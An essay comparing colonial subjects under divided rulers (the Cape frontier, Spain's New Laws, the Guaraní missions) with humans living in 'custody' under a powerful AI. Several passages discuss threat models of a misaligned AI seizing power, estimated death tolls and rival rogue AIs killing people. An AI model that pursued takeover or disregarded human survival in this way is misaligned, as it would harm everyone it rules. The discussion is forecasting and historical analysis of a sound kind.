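# Whether Divided Colonial Rulers Protected Their Subjects, and Whether an AI Would Be Divided in the Same Way

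## Who ruled a colony, and what is being asked about AI

In most European colonies, settlers, missionaries, traders and officials shared power over the colonized people and quarrelled about how to use it. Sometimes the home government was involved too, as when the Spanish Crown issued the New Laws of 1542 against the wishes of its colonists in the Americas. Historians disagree about how these quarrels affected the colonized people. The quarrels may have prevented the worst of what the colonizers intended, or they may only have decided which colonizers got the use of the land and labour.

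The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some writers have compared humanity under a powerful AI to a colonized people. Colonized peoples did badly, but many survived, and some kept land, legal rights or communities of their own. If they owed any of that to divisions among their rulers, an undivided ruler could leave its subjects worse off than colonized peoples were.

### The groups on the ruling side

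The eastern frontier of the Cape Colony, in present-day South Africa, had all four groups. Britain took the colony in 1806 to keep Napoleon from getting its port, and inherited a population of Dutch-speaking farmers. Those farmers had already subjugated the Khoikhoi, many of whom worked for them as servants. Further east the Xhosa still lived in independent chiefdoms and raised cattle. *Colonial Discourse and the Colonisation of Queen Adelaide Province, South Africa* (Lester, 1998) follows the British groups on this frontier through a war with the Xhosa in 1834–35 and its aftermath.

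Settlers wanted land and people to work it. In 1819 the British government chose 4,000 emigrants from 90,000 applicants and gave them farms in a district its troops had earlier driven the Xhosa from. The government did not let them have slaves, so they hired Khoikhoi families or bought servants from Dutch masters. In the 1830s wool exports gave them a reason to want Xhosa pasture as well.

Missionaries wanted converts, and they wanted those converts to work regularly, wear European clothes and keep women in the house instead of the fields. This was easiest to arrange in communities the mission ran. Johannes van der Kemp and James Read of the London Missionary Society sheltered Khoikhoi at their stations, and farmers short of labour loathed them for it. John Philip, whom the society sent out in 1819 to restore order after a scandal, had the largest part in drafting Ordinance 50 of 1828. Until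 then, Khoikhoi had to work for a farmer to get a pass, and the authorities could arrest anyone without one as a vagrant. The ordinance ended that system and removed the other legal distinctions between Khoikhoi and colonists. But Philip also wanted the Xhosa under British rule, arguing that the colonists would otherwise wipe them out.

Traders needed the Xhosa to have something to sell. They exchanged beads, ironware and guns for ivory, hides and cattle, and one trader boasted of profits between 20 and 100 percent. The trade was illegal for some years, so traders who crossed the border had no soldiers to protect them and depended on the good faith of the Xhosa, who usually showed it. More than 170 settlers petitioned the governor to open the trade, arguing that his restrictions caused the cattle raids on colonial farms. Some traders also raised the issue of the land the Xhosa had lost.

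Officials wanted revenue, order and a good name in the metropole (the home country and its government). At the Cape, the British government mainly wanted to spend as little as possible. The early governors were soldiers who sought to seal the frontier. In 1812 their troops destroyed Xhosa homesteads and crops and drove the survivors across the Fish River. The metropole did not always support its governors. Sir Benjamin D'Urban annexed some 7,000 square miles of Xhosa territory in May 1835, but the imperial government pressured the colony into giving it up by the end of 1836.

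These labels describe interests more than fixed sets of people. Many of the Cape traders had come out as settlers, as had the missionary John Ayliff, who arrived in 1820. Interests also changed over time. Once wool seemed to offer a better future, merchants in Graham's Town joined the landowners in wanting Xhosa land, and Lester finds that the war of 1834–35 then led most of the remaining settlers to side with them. A division therefore means a lasting conflict of interest between groups on the ruling side. Each group must have some power of its own, such as troops, money, a newspaper or friends in Parliament, so a clergyman whose protests the government can ignore does not count.

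### What counts as protection

Suppose an empire has recently conquered a valley of a thousand farming families. Settlers nearby want 200 days of unpaid work a year from each family. A mission wants the families to live around its church. The governor wants a tax in grain and no rebellion. The missionaries warn him that the families are about to flee. He would lose their tax, so he caps the forced labour at 50 days a year and sends a magistrate who fines any settler who takes more. Each family now does 150 fewer days of forced labour a year than the settlers wanted.

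The governor could instead respond to the same warning by taking the families away from the settlers and making them build his roads for 200 days a year. Or he could hand them to the mission, which would work them just as long in its own fields. Either way, the settlers would lose the quarrel, but little would change for a family in the valley except who oversaw their work.

The two outcomes differ in protection, which here means a measurable gain for subjects, in life, liberty, land or labour terms, over what the harshest group would have imposed. This is a low bar, since the families in the first version count as protected even though they do 50 days of forced labour that they did not do before the conquest. Comparing their situation with life before the conquest would be the right way to judge colonialism, but it would not show whether a quarrel among colonizers made any difference, which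 is the question here.

This measure is hard to apply because what the harshest group would have done did not fully happen. A historian has to infer it from what the group asked for, how it acted where nobody opposed it, and what followed when the opposition gave way. For example, a few years after Ordinance 50, many Cape settlers were agitating for a vagrancy law that would restore their control over Khoikhoi labour. The harshest group could also change with the issue, since settlers pressed hardest over labour but officials ordered the expulsions of 1812.

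Colonial subjects could also gain for reasons unrelated to divisions among their rulers. During the war, D'Urban and his commander Harry Smith planned to drive the hostile Xhosa chiefdoms east of the Kei River. Most of those chiefdoms stayed where they were, which Lester attributes to Xhosa resistance, especially in mountains that the colonial troops could not clear. Gains of this kind are not evidence that divisions protected colonial subjects.

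Colonial governments used the word "protection" in another sense. *Colonization and humanitarianism* (Lester and Dussart, 2014) traces it from the Protectors of Slaves, officials Britain appointed in the Caribbean and at the Cape, to the Protectorates of Aborigines it established in Australia and New Zealand between 1838 and 1840. British emigrants were seizing indigenous land on an unprecedented scale in those years, and the men who ran these policies tried to reconcile the seizure with the welfare of the people losing it. The existence of an official Protector therefore does not show whether a people fared better than they would have if the settlers had been left unchecked.

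### AI custody

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Much of the writing about such systems is about whether one could seize power and whether everyone would then die. AI custody is a different outcome, in which humans survive but an AI decides how they live. A sudden takeover could lead to it, and so could a slow loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loss, in which AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, and people lose the influence that voting and consumer choice once gave them, without any single event marking the change.

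Estimates of how likely humans are to survive an AI takeover are guesses. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at about 25 percent. If humans avoid extinction, he expects around 35 percent of people to die, which brings the expected toll to roughly half of everyone alive. He thinks many would live mainly because keeping them alive would take few resources. It might delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival could be enough. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that an AI would have some such motive, either from its own preferences or because another party would reward it. A reader who replied to the notes put that likelihood at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

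In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter put the chance that a takeover would kill billions closer to 50 percent than 99. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because humans would fight back rather than let industry destroy their habitat. None of these figures rests on data, and Greenblatt describes his own notes as low-effort, but they make custody a serious enough possibility to consider. Life in custody might be poor, since the slight preference Greenblatt has in mind could be satisfied by keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled.

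Discussions of AI often draw a comparison with colonialism. *The Silicon Conquistadors*, an article in E-International Relations, cites a passage from a 2024 book by Henry Kissinger and his co-authors that likens the arrival of AI to that of the conquistadors. The article then raises the prospect of humans as a "subjugated species". *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from an AI, compares a future superintelligence to the British in Australia and the Spanish in Mexico and Peru. It mostly treats each colonizer as a single agent with a single purpose. The divisions it describes in Mexico and Peru are among the colonized. Hernán Cortés found allies among peoples discontented with Aztec rule, and Francisco Pizarro exploited an Inca civil war.

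Writers offer these comparisons as warnings, but the comparisons may be too hopeful. A Khoikhoi family in the 1820s could sometimes leave a farmer for a mission station, because farmers and missionaries wanted different things from the family. People under a ruler with one set of goals have no second party to go to. Each colonial group also wanted something that only living subjects could supply, whether work, converts, trade or taxes, while an AI that can do all human work might want nothing from humans. But if the colonial quarrels never protected anybody, their absence under an AI would remove no protection, and the comparisons would not be too hopeful in this respect.

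Much depends on what form the AI takes. It might be a unified agent, which acts on a single set of goals whether it runs in one place or many. It might be many instances of one model, each a running copy with its own task and memory. Instances with identical goals would amount to a unified agent, but separate tasks and memories might also cause their goals to diverge, making them more like a colonial society. Or there might be rival AIs, which are separate systems with different goals, none of them able to rule alone.

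Rival AIs look most like the divided colonizers, but humans would not necessarily be safer under them. Redwood Research gives two reasons. First, AIs in an industrial race that they could not agree to slow might each find that sparing humans would set it back too much. Second, the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would gain from killing people on a large scale.

One view of colonial rule is that divisions among the rulers protected subjects, because groups with power of their own blocked or softened what the harshest group wanted. The opposing view is that the rulers were quarrelling over control, and that subjects mostly exchanged one master for another. *Christianity and Colonialism in South Africa*, an essay on missions to the Tswana, gives some support to the second view. According to its abstract, the missions had an ambiguous effect on formal politics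 but stamped Western capitalist culture on everyday life. Many expect that an AI and its copies would not divide, since they would share the same goals. The remaining view is that rival AIs would divide, and that humans might gain if one side needed their help, or the rivals might settle with each other, as the European powers did when they partitioned Africa.

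## The case that divisions protected subjects: Spain and the New Laws

The best evidence that divisions among colonizers could protect their subjects comes from Spanish America, where the Crown spent much of the sixteenth century at odds with its own settlers. Both sides wanted the work and tribute of the people they called Indians. The settlers got these first through the encomienda, a royal grant that entitled its holder, the encomendero, to the tribute and labour of a group of Indians. The encomendero got no title to the Indians' land and had a duty to see that they became Christians. The system took shape on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, where colonists sent the native Taíno to dig for gold.

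### From a sermon to a royal law

The first public attack on the system was a sermon by Montesinos, a Dominican friar, who told the colonists of Hispaniola on 21 December 1511 that they were living in mortal sin because of their cruelty to innocent people. In the version printed as the *Christmas Eve Sermon of 1511*, he asks them "by what right or justice do you hold these Indians" in slavery, and accuses them of working people to death for gold. We know his words through Bartolomé de las Casas, who campaigned for the same cause and chose what to record. His account appears in English as *The Cry of Montesinos*.

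King Ferdinand first ordered Montesinos back to Spain for punishment, according to RallyPoint's *The Burgos Laws of 1512*. But when the friar put his case in person, the king had scholars and churchmen draw up rules for the treatment of Indians. They met more than twenty times, and *The Laws of Burgos* followed on 27 December 1512. By RallyPoint's summary, the laws gave Indians forty days' rest after five months of gold mining, forbade colonists to use them as pack animals, and barred pregnant women and children under 14 from heavy work. They left the encomienda in place, so the Indians still lived under the colonists the rules were meant to restrain. The Taíno population collapsed within a generation.

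Las Casas, a priest, was a colonist himself at the time. He had joined in the conquest of Cuba and received an encomienda there. *Prophet and Apostle* relates that a Dominican confessor refused him absolution, and that in 1514 he turned against the encomienda system. He spent much of the next fifty years trying to persuade the Crown to end it. *La crisis de las Leyes Nuevas* describes two parties that formed over the issue. One consisted of the settlers and people in Spain who had political or business ties to them. The other included Las Casas and his allies, a large section of Spanish opinion, and Indians who wrote letters or came to argue in person.

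In 1542 Las Casas spoke before the body that Charles V, Ferdinand's grandson, had assembled to advise him on colonial law. According to Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru*, Las Casas argued that Indians were free by the law of nature and that, as vassals of the Crown, they had a right to its protection. He also warned that the settlers would gradually exterminate them unless the government stepped in. Charles had a financial reason to heed this warning, since part of his income came from Indian tribute.

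Charles signed the New Laws in Barcelona on 20 November 1542. The biographical chapter *The New Laws* (2012) connects Las Casas with them more closely than it connects anyone else.

### What Charles ordered

The Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* gives the main clauses in English. The laws banned enslaving Indians for any reason, including war and rebellion. Judges had to free existing slaves unless the owner could show a legitimate title, and had to appoint and pay someone to argue for slaves who had no advocate. Nobody could make Indians carry loads unpaid or against their will. Charles set the death penalty for taking a free Indian to the pearl fisheries, where many Indians and Africans had died. The bishop and the judge in Venezuela were to close the fisheries if they could not prevent the deaths of the slaves who worked there.

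The clauses on encomiendas went further. They immediately took Indians away from churchmen, monasteries, hospitals and officials, even officials who resigned. They did the same to anyone who had no proper title, anyone the judges found guilty of serious mistreatment, and the main culprits in a recent civil war among the conquerors of Peru. Colonists with very large grants had to give up part of them. Charles named some of these colonists in New Spain, the colony centred on Mexico, including the explorer Francisco Vázquez de Coronado.

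Other encomenderos could keep their Indians for life. When they died, the Indians would revert to the Crown, because Charles prohibited all new grants and the inheritance, sale or gift of old ones. A widow and children might receive a pension from the tribute. If officials had applied these clauses, no encomenderos would have been left within a lifetime.

In every case the Indians and their tribute passed to the king, which was part of the laws' purpose. The conquerors of Mexico and Peru were armed men months away from Spain. If their sons and grandsons inherited the Indians, the families would become a hereditary nobility able to defy the Crown, as great lords in Spain had done. *The New Laws* describes Charles as determined to control the conquistadors, but also treats the laws as applying new theories about human freedom and rights.

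It is hard to say which motive mattered more, but the case for protection does not depend on the answer. The friars won a sympathetic hearing in 1512, but the resulting limits on working conditions left the encomenderos' power intact. In 1542 the friars asked for something that would also make the king safer and richer, and he challenged the encomenderos directly.

### Revolt and retreat

Charles sent Blasco Núñez Vela to Peru as its first viceroy, the king's deputy in the colony, and Núñez Vela began enforcing the laws strictly. Encomenderos who expected to lose their Indians, or to be unable to pass them on to their children, joined Gonzalo Pizarro, brother of the conqueror Francisco. Pizarro's army killed the viceroy in battle in 1546. In New Spain the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, held back the contested clauses and avoided a rebellion. Burkholder, in *New Laws of 1542*, considers Mendoza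 the wiser of the two viceroys.

By then Charles had given way. In 1545 he revoked the ban on inheritance and let encomenderos pass their grants on for one more generation. Pedro de la Gasca, the priest he sent to recover Peru, drew away many of Pizarro's followers with pardons, then defeated and executed him in 1548. Royal rule was secure again, but Gasca rewarded his supporters with about 150 encomiendas, the kind of grant the New Laws were meant to end.

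Other parts of the programme survived, including the ban on slavery, but the ban's effect depended on the local authorities. Andrés Reséndez's *The Other Slavery*, excerpted in Far Outliers' *Redefining New World Slavery, 1500s* (2025), describes liberations in the Americas as few and extremely difficult. In Venezuela, officials announced the laws but did not enforce them. Slave raids continued at Cubagua and Margarita, the pearl islands whose fisheries Charles had been ready to close.

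Owners also used the exception for legitimate title, which let a man keep his slaves if he brought the right papers to a magistrate. *Why Indigenous Slavery Continued in Spanish America after the New Laws* cites a royal letter of 1550 to the viceroy of New Spain about the Indians' liberty, and another of 1558 in connection with owners who resisted giving freed slaves their back pay. The ban did not cover Africans, whom Las Casas had once proposed importing in the Indians' place. According to *Early Puebla and the Question of Labor, 1531–1570*, the New Laws gradually led to some rights for Indians in the Mexican city of Puebla but did nothing for its growing Black population.

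The ban still counts as protection for the people it freed, and it put the burden of proof on owners. Before 1542 a colonist could cite a war or a rebellion as grounds for making new slaves. Afterwards he needed a title to his slaves from before the ban, except in places like Venezuela, where nobody would ask for one.

In 1549 the Crown tried to limit what encomenderos could demand from the Indians they still held by prohibiting personal service. An encomendero could still collect tribute in goods or money, but not in labour. The royal judges in Lima delayed announcing the ban because they feared making a tense situation worse. When the ban reached Peru, it helped set off another revolt, under Francisco Hernández Girón, which was still going on in 1554.

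The ban weakened the encomenderos' control over labour but did not end forced work. University of Minnesota's *Encomenderos to corregidores* dates the Crown's own labour draft in New Spain, the repartimiento, to 1550, a year after the ban. Royal officials assigned Indians to employers, who owed them a wage, but the Indians could not refuse to go.

Las Casas continued his campaign in a book of 1552, in which he compared the encomienda to handing people over to "a gang of devils". Gresham College's *Early Protestant Missions to the Americas* judges that the book partly succeeded in persuading the authorities in Spain to curb the abuses. The Crown was still making laws for Indians long after his death. When it published its collected colonial laws in 1681, it devoted one of the nine books to Indians. Tyler (1980) translates that book in *The Indian Cause in the Spanish Laws of the Indies*.

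### The bids over perpetual encomiendas

The encomenderos of Peru wanted to hold their Indians forever, not just for a second life, and since the Crown was short of money, they offered to buy the right. Lamana (2023), in *«Lo que piden los indios»*, follows the contest from 1554, when Antonio de Ribera, a rich Lima encomendero, took their petition to Spain. His opponents later put the offer at around seven million pesos. Ribera argued that rich and secure encomenderos would end the wars among Spaniards, and that the Indian population would grow again once there was peace.

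He also attached conditions, asking the king to let no more Spaniards move to Peru, to halve the royal tax on mined gold, and to let encomenderos choose the priests who taught their Indians. Indians would be allowed to hire themselves out to the mines at rates set by the local magistrates, which in practice meant by the encomenderos.

In 1560 Las Casas and another Dominican, Domingo de Santo Tomás, made a rival offer in the name of Peru's caciques (the hereditary Andean lords) and their towns. They promised 100,000 ducats more than whatever the encomenderos would pay, or two million if the encomenderos' offer fell through. In return they wanted the king to place the Indians under the Crown and never grant them away again. The Indians would then pay half the existing tribute, and less if the harvest failed or a town lost people. Encomenderos and their households would have to stay out of Indian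 towns, and colonists would have to return the land and water they had taken. The king would also have to consult the towns' representatives about their affairs, much as he consulted the Castilian parliament.

The friars also appealed to the Crown's old fear, warning that perpetual grants would leave the king lord of nothing except the roads, and that the encomenderos would then take those too.

The king sent commissioners to Lima in 1561 to gather information and give an opinion. They invited the Spanish towns, but not the Indians, to send delegates. Indian communities around Cuzco held their own assemblies and sent representatives to Lima with an offer. When Cuzco's Spanish council complained, the viceroy and the commissioners sent a judge to take control and seize the papers. The official record of the talks gives a detailed daily account but does not mention the assemblies or their offer.

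An anonymous list of 23 requests has survived, and Lamana thinks it may be a copy of the conditions the assemblies agreed on. The friars had stressed the rights of the caciques, but some of these requests were also for protection from the caciques. They included a fixed limit on what each community owed its lords, and the return of communal land that Spaniards had bought from caciques who did not own it. Lamana argues that the assemblies were an Indian initiative with no friars present, and that some of the delegates were commoners. Many accounts of the period instead portray ordinary Indians as tools of the friars or of their own lords.

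The talks between the commissioners and the encomenderos broke down in December 1561 over the price and the encomenderos' demand for the power to judge civil and criminal cases. The Crown never made Peru's encomiendas perpetual as a general rule. Andean families therefore escaped a permanent lordship with its own courts, which the harshest group had asked for in writing. That written request gives historians a clearer view than they usually get of what settlers would have done unopposed.

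It is less clear how much the Indians' bid contributed. It gave the king a reason to think he could get as much money without creating a nobility, but the encomenderos and the officials had enough to disagree about without it. The Crown was also a limited ally, since its officials listened to an offer that two Dominicans brought to court but suppressed the one that Indians had organized themselves.

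### The General Indian Court

Few Indians could bargain with the king, but many had complaints about fields, beatings or taxes. The New Laws had told judges to settle Indian cases quickly, without the delays that lawyers caused, and to follow Indian custom unless it was plainly unjust. Indians used the courts eagerly, and according to the University of California Press description of a history by Woodrow Borah, the volume of lawsuits caused so much upheaval that Spanish administrators and jurists became alarmed. New Spain responded by creating the General Indian Court, which began work in 1592.

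A village or an individual could bring a complaint to the court in Mexico City. The court's legal aides handled the case, and the viceroy decided it himself. To pay the aides, every Indian family contributed half a real a year, a sixteenth of a peso, whether or not it ever went to court. Borah called this "justice by insurance". Indians therefore paid for their own protection, and villages also had to pay for the journey. Most complaints arrived between May and July, and few came in the autumn, when people were needed for the maize harvest.

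*Justice as Checks and Balances* (Franco-Vivanco, 2021) studies about 14,000 claims from the court's archive and uses a historian's notes on 1,893 of the early ones, from 1589 to 1688. Indian towns brought about half of those. At least 36 percent were against local officials, and at least 15 percent were against local elites. The notes do not identify the accused in another 41 percent. The viceroy learned from such complaints what his subordinates were doing, and he had few other ways of finding out.

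In Franco-Vivanco's theory, the Crown gave Indians access to justice to limit the power of local elites, and it ruled for Indians most readily when a case could make those elites stronger. The rulings before 1700 fit this fairly well. Claims about land were about 18 percentage points more likely to succeed than others, and claims about mistreatment about 6 points. Claims about taxes were about 10 points less likely to succeed. The viceroy was more willing to stop a landowner from taking a village's fields than to reduce the Crown's income. After 1700, when a new dynasty strengthened the royal bureaucracy, the advantage for land claims fell to about 3 points and the advantage for mistreatment claims disappeared.

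Franco-Vivanco identified favourable rulings from key words in the archive's summaries, so he could not tell whether a village actually got its field back. His figures also do not show what would have happened without a strong royal court.

*Crown Versus Settler Colonialism in Mexico* (Galán 2024) comes closer to answering the second question. New Spain had two royal courts of appeal. The viceroy presided over the Mexico City court, which had more judges and the means to enforce its rulings. The Guadalajara court had fewer judges and less ability to enforce its rulings, and settlers could easily bribe or bully its judges. The boundary between the two jurisdictions resulted from a rivalry between two conquistadors, and Galán finds no sign that the land or the people on either side differed beforehand. Comparing villages near the boundary is therefore a rough way to see what difference it made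 when the Crown could resist the settlers.

Galán used software to classify nearly 70,000 court records. On the Mexico City side, villages brought 1.6 more appeals per thousand Indian inhabitants, and almost all of the difference was in property cases. Indian litigants there were also 71 percentage points more likely to win, compared with an average of 48 percent. An effect that large calls for some caution, especially since this is a working paper and Galán used an algorithm to determine who had won. Still, the direction of the effect supports the case for protection, since Indians kept more of their land where royal judges could stand up to settlers.

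### Deaths and the mines at Potosí

Throughout these years Indians went on dying in enormous numbers. According to Galán, the population fell from about 22 million to 1 million, although the first figure is a high estimate of the population before the conquest. It is reasonable to ask why so few were left if the Crown was protecting its subjects.

Most of them died in epidemics, which would have come whoever governed. The settlers might have made the losses worse if nobody had restrained them, but we cannot tell from the population figures alone. Franco-Vivanco looked for an effect of the General Indian Court and found that provinces where it had ruled in favor of more claimants were slightly less likely to lose population in the following decade, but the result is statistically weak. A second test, on the size of the change in population, could be read as suggesting the opposite. There is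 no good evidence that the court saved many lives.

The deaths of so many of the Indians the Crown claimed to protect also helped it win its quarrel with the encomenderos, according to Garfias and Sellars in *Elite Conflict, Demographic Collapse, and the Transition to Direct Rule*. They find that royal officials replaced encomenderos sooner in the parts of Mexico where population fell faster. To check that the deaths were the cause, they used tree rings to identify the swings between drought and rain that preceded the worst epidemics. They argue that with fewer Indians there was less danger of a rebellion, so the Crown had less need of the encomenderos to guard against one, and that the encomenderos themselves became less able and less willing to resist the Crown.

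A harder objection concerns how the Crown used its power once it had it. In the 1570s Viceroy Francisco de Toledo reorganized Peru. He planned to move at least a million and a half people into new towns, where officials and priests could supervise them. Andean nobles, partly to save their own position, offered him 800,000 pesos to abandon the plan, but he refused.

Toledo also set up the mita, a labour draft adapted from an Inca practice, to supply the silver mines at Potosí in present-day Bolivia. Each year the highland provinces under the draft had to send about a seventh of their adult men, more than 13,000 in all. The caciques had to fill the quota and were liable for any shortfall. Some men walked for weeks to reach Potosí, often with their families. They usually worked one week in three for the mine owner, at a wage below what free workers earned, and many took other jobs in the weeks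 between to support themselves. The Crown took a share of the silver. The mita lasted until 1812, and economists still find poorer households in the areas that supplied its workers.

A defender of the Crown could reply that protection only means doing better than the harshest group would have allowed. The encomenderos had also wanted Indians for the mines, at wages they would set themselves, and the mita at least worked by rotation and required some pay. But the mita drew men from provinces hundreds of miles away, on a scale no encomendero could have organized alone. It is difficult to argue that taking power from the encomenderos reduced the burden of forced labour for those provinces.

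The mita does not undo the gains against slavery in New Spain or over land near Mexico City, but it suggests why those gains did not extend to Potosí. In 1542 the friars had asked the king to act against men he already feared, whereas opponents of the mita were asking the king to give up silver that paid for his armies.

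## The same case in later empires: missionaries and traders against settlers and companies

The friars who campaigned for the New Laws had no soldiers and depended on what the king wanted and could enforce. Missionaries and merchants in later colonies could report what settlers or companies were doing, but they too needed a government to stop it. In Paraguay, the Cape, Bechuanaland and the Congo they persuaded a government to act, and colonized people benefited, though some of the gains lasted only a few years.

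### The Guaraní missions

Paraguay was a poor province without silver, and its colonists lived off the labour of the Guaraní. Matienzo Castillo (2008), in *La encomienda y las reducciones jesuíticas de América Meridional*, explains that the Crown renewed its ban on personal service in 1601 but made an exception for the region. Encomenderos there kept taking labour instead of tribute, from women and children as well as men. In 1611 Francisco de Alfaro, a judge from the royal court at Charcas in present-day Bolivia, drew up rules under which a man would owe five pesos a year or a month's work, and women and children would owe nothing. The colonists sent an agent to Spain to object, and in 1618 the Crown raised the amounts to six pesos or two months. Many encomenderos ignored these limits too.

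The Jesuits, a Catholic order new to the province, supported Alfaro. Their local head called personal service a form of slavery, and angry colonists stopped giving the order alms. A Jesuit then asked colleagues in Lima whether a priest could absolve a colonist who broke Alfaro's rules. Four theologians replied in 1613 that breaking the rules was a mortal sin. Las Casas's confessor had put the same kind of pressure on him a century earlier.

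The Jesuits also wanted the Guaraní to live in mission towns under their own priests. They agreed with Alfaro and the governor that people in these towns would not belong to any encomienda. Catholic Answers' *Reductions of Paraguay* cites a royal order of 1607 that barred colonists from making serfs of converts and exempted them from taxes for ten years. *Jesuits as Petitioners* (Carvalho, 2023) counts 13 missions founded by 1628 in the Guairá, a frontier region east of Paraguay, where the priests claimed to have reached more than 40,000 people. Historians give protection from forced labour as one reason the Guaraní joined the missions.

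In 1630 the court at Charcas ruled that mission Indians could spend two months a year on the yerba maté plantations of Maracayú, but only if they were willing. The caciques of San Ignacio, who were Guaraní leaders, asked the king to "order us not to go to Maracayú even if we want to", because they expected the Spaniards to take people by force and call them volunteers. The Jesuits translated the petition and shared its aim, so it may not be entirely the caciques' own work.

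A greater danger came from São Paulo in Brazil, whose colonists made a business of raiding the interior for slaves. Their 1628–29 expedition of 900 Portuguese and 2,200 Indian allies carried off thousands of people from the missions. Estimates of the total number of captives taken in these decades range from 100,000 to 300,000. The higher figure comes from the Spanish Crown, and some historians think it is exaggerated. The missions had made raiding easier by gathering people in a few known places.

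Spain and Portugal shared a king at the time, but that did not stop the raids. Two Jesuits followed the captives of 1629 into Brazil and obtained an order for their release from the governor-general. When an official took the order to São Paulo, the townspeople threatened to kill him and drove him out. In Paraguay some encomenderos sided with the raiders, because the missions kept Guaraní labour from them. Jesuits accused one Spanish officer of letting the raiders pass in exchange for slaves. They also said the governor, Luis de Céspedes Xería, was supplying a sugar mill in Rio de Janeiro that he had received as a dowry. He in turn accused the Jesuits of arming the Indians and keeping workers from the encomenderos.

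In 1631 the Jesuit Antonio Ruiz de Montoya led about 12,000 Guaraní out of the Guairá, many of them in a fleet of 700 canoes. Spanish settlers built a palisade by the Paraná waterfalls and tried to seize them there, but they were too few to stop the Guaraní and their priests from forcing a way through. One historian whom Carvalho cites estimates that only a third completed the journey. Hunger and epidemics killed many of the others, and raiders captured some.

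The order then sent Ruiz de Montoya to Madrid, where he asked the king to set up a court of the Inquisition in Rio de Janeiro. He claimed that the raiders were secret Jews or Protestants, which would make slave-raiding a religious crime that the king could punish in Portuguese territory. In September 1639 Philip IV agreed to almost everything he wanted, including the return of captives and banishment for slavers. But Portugal broke away from Spain in December 1640, before royal officials could carry out the plan, so the Jesuits' most successful lobbying did nothing for the captives.

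Guns gave the Guaraní more protection. They had been collecting firearms for some time, although the Jesuits were careful about admitting it. Svriz-Wucherer (2022), in *That in the Reducciones Had Been Noise of Weapons*, reports that one cacique got a shotgun from a Spanish settler for a canoe and two pigs. Mission workshops later made guns, and Jesuit brothers who had been soldiers trained the men to use them. In 1639 the governor of Paraguay led 70 Spaniards and a Guaraní force against the raiders. He withdrew partway through the battle, but the Guaraní fought on and recovered 2,000 captives. A few days later the governor released the Portuguese prisoners and reprimanded the Guaraní.

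In March 1641 about 3,000 Guaraní surprised and defeated 400 Paulistas and their 2,500 Indian allies near the Mbororé river. The Paulistas did not attack the area again for nine years. It is unclear whether the Guaraní had royal permission for their guns when they fought. Svriz-Wucherer cites a May 1640 decree ordering the viceroy of Peru to supply them, while Carvalho describes a 1642 decree that left the decision to the viceroy, who sent guns in 1646.

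Like the Xhosa in their mountains, the Guaraní owed this victory to their own fighting. But they fought with firearms, which European empires seldom let colonized peoples have. The Jesuits would have lost their missions if the raids had continued, and the Crown needed soldiers on that frontier after Portugal became an enemy. The encomenderos would have preferred the Guaraní unarmed and working in their fields, so the division among the colonizers helped the Guaraní keep their weapons.

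The Crown recognized the mission Guaraní as a royal militia in 1647. They received no pay, and governors also used them against other Indian peoples. In return they paid tribute directly to the king, eventually one peso a man each year. Elsewhere in Paraguay the encomienda survived to the end of colonial rule, so mission families were better off in this respect than their neighbours. According to HistoryNet, the missions at one point had more than 140,000 inhabitants in 30 towns.

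Their position still depended on the Crown. In 1661 the Crown ordered them to store their guns in Asunción, days away from the towns the guns were meant to defend, and it reversed the order only in 1679. Also in 1661, some Guaraní captains back from serving the Crown in Buenos Aires tried to take over the government of the missions and leave the priests only the churches. Five towns joined them before the Jesuits and the older chiefs ended the revolt.

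In 1750 Spain and Portugal settled their border in the Treaty of Madrid. Spain wanted Colonia do Sacramento, a Portuguese port on the River Plate that smugglers used to avoid Spanish taxes. In exchange, it gave up the land east of the Uruguay river, including seven mission towns whose some 30,000 people had to leave. The Jesuit leadership told its priests to cooperate. The Guaraní town councils refused, reminding the Spanish authorities how long they had defended this land for the king. Spain and Portugal sent a joint army, which killed about 1,500 Guaraní at the battle of Caiboaté in 1756.

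The two governments cancelled the treaty in 1761, and the Guaraní got their towns back. In 1767 Charles III expelled the Jesuits from all his territories, mostly for reasons that had little to do with Paraguay. Civil administrators took over the missions, and by the early nineteenth century the population had fallen by about half. The arrangement had kept most mission families out of the encomienda for about 150 years and large slave raids away for a century. The Guaraní lost much of that protection once a settlement with Portugal mattered more to the Crown than having a militia.

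### Philip, Ordinance 50 and the Select Committee

The missionaries at the Cape could appeal to Parliament, though they had no militia. One of them, John Philip, went to London in 1826 and two years later published *Researches in South Africa*, about the colony's treatment of the Khoikhoi. He worked with Thomas Fowell Buxton, a member of Parliament who was becoming the leader of the campaign against slavery. In July 1828 the British government accepted Buxton's motion calling for the Khoikhoi to have the same freedom as other subjects.

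The acting governor, Richard Bourke, issued Ordinance 50 that same week, before the news could have reached Cape Town. Philip's campaign had prepared the way for it, but Bourke was also following the advice of Andries Stockenström, a frontier official born in the colony. Philip then persuaded the government in London to confirm the ordinance in a form that the Cape authorities could not change without London's consent.

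Besides abolishing passes, the ordinance stopped farmers from using children to keep the parents on the farm. Under a rule of 1812, a farmer who had supported a servant's child up to the age of eight could keep the child as an apprentice for another ten years, so the parents could not leave without leaving the child behind. The ordinance required parental consent for apprenticeships. It also limited spoken labour contracts to a month and written ones to a year, and confirmed that Khoikhoi could own land.

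Few of them owned land, however, and many went on working for the same farmers because they had no other way to live. In 1829 Stockenström settled some Khoikhoi families on farms in the Kat River valley, where several thousand people eventually lived. The government had just taken the land from the Xhosa chief Maqoma and expelled him, and it wanted the new settlers to serve as a buffer between his people and the colony.

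The Khoikhoi also defended the ordinance themselves. In 1834, when slavery was about to end and farmers expected to lose workers, the Cape's legislative council passed the vagrancy law the farmers had been demanding. It would have let officials arrest people without work and force them to take it. Khoikhoi at Kat River and the mission stations held meetings and signed petitions against the law. Because it conflicted with Ordinance 50, it needed approval from the British government, which refused.

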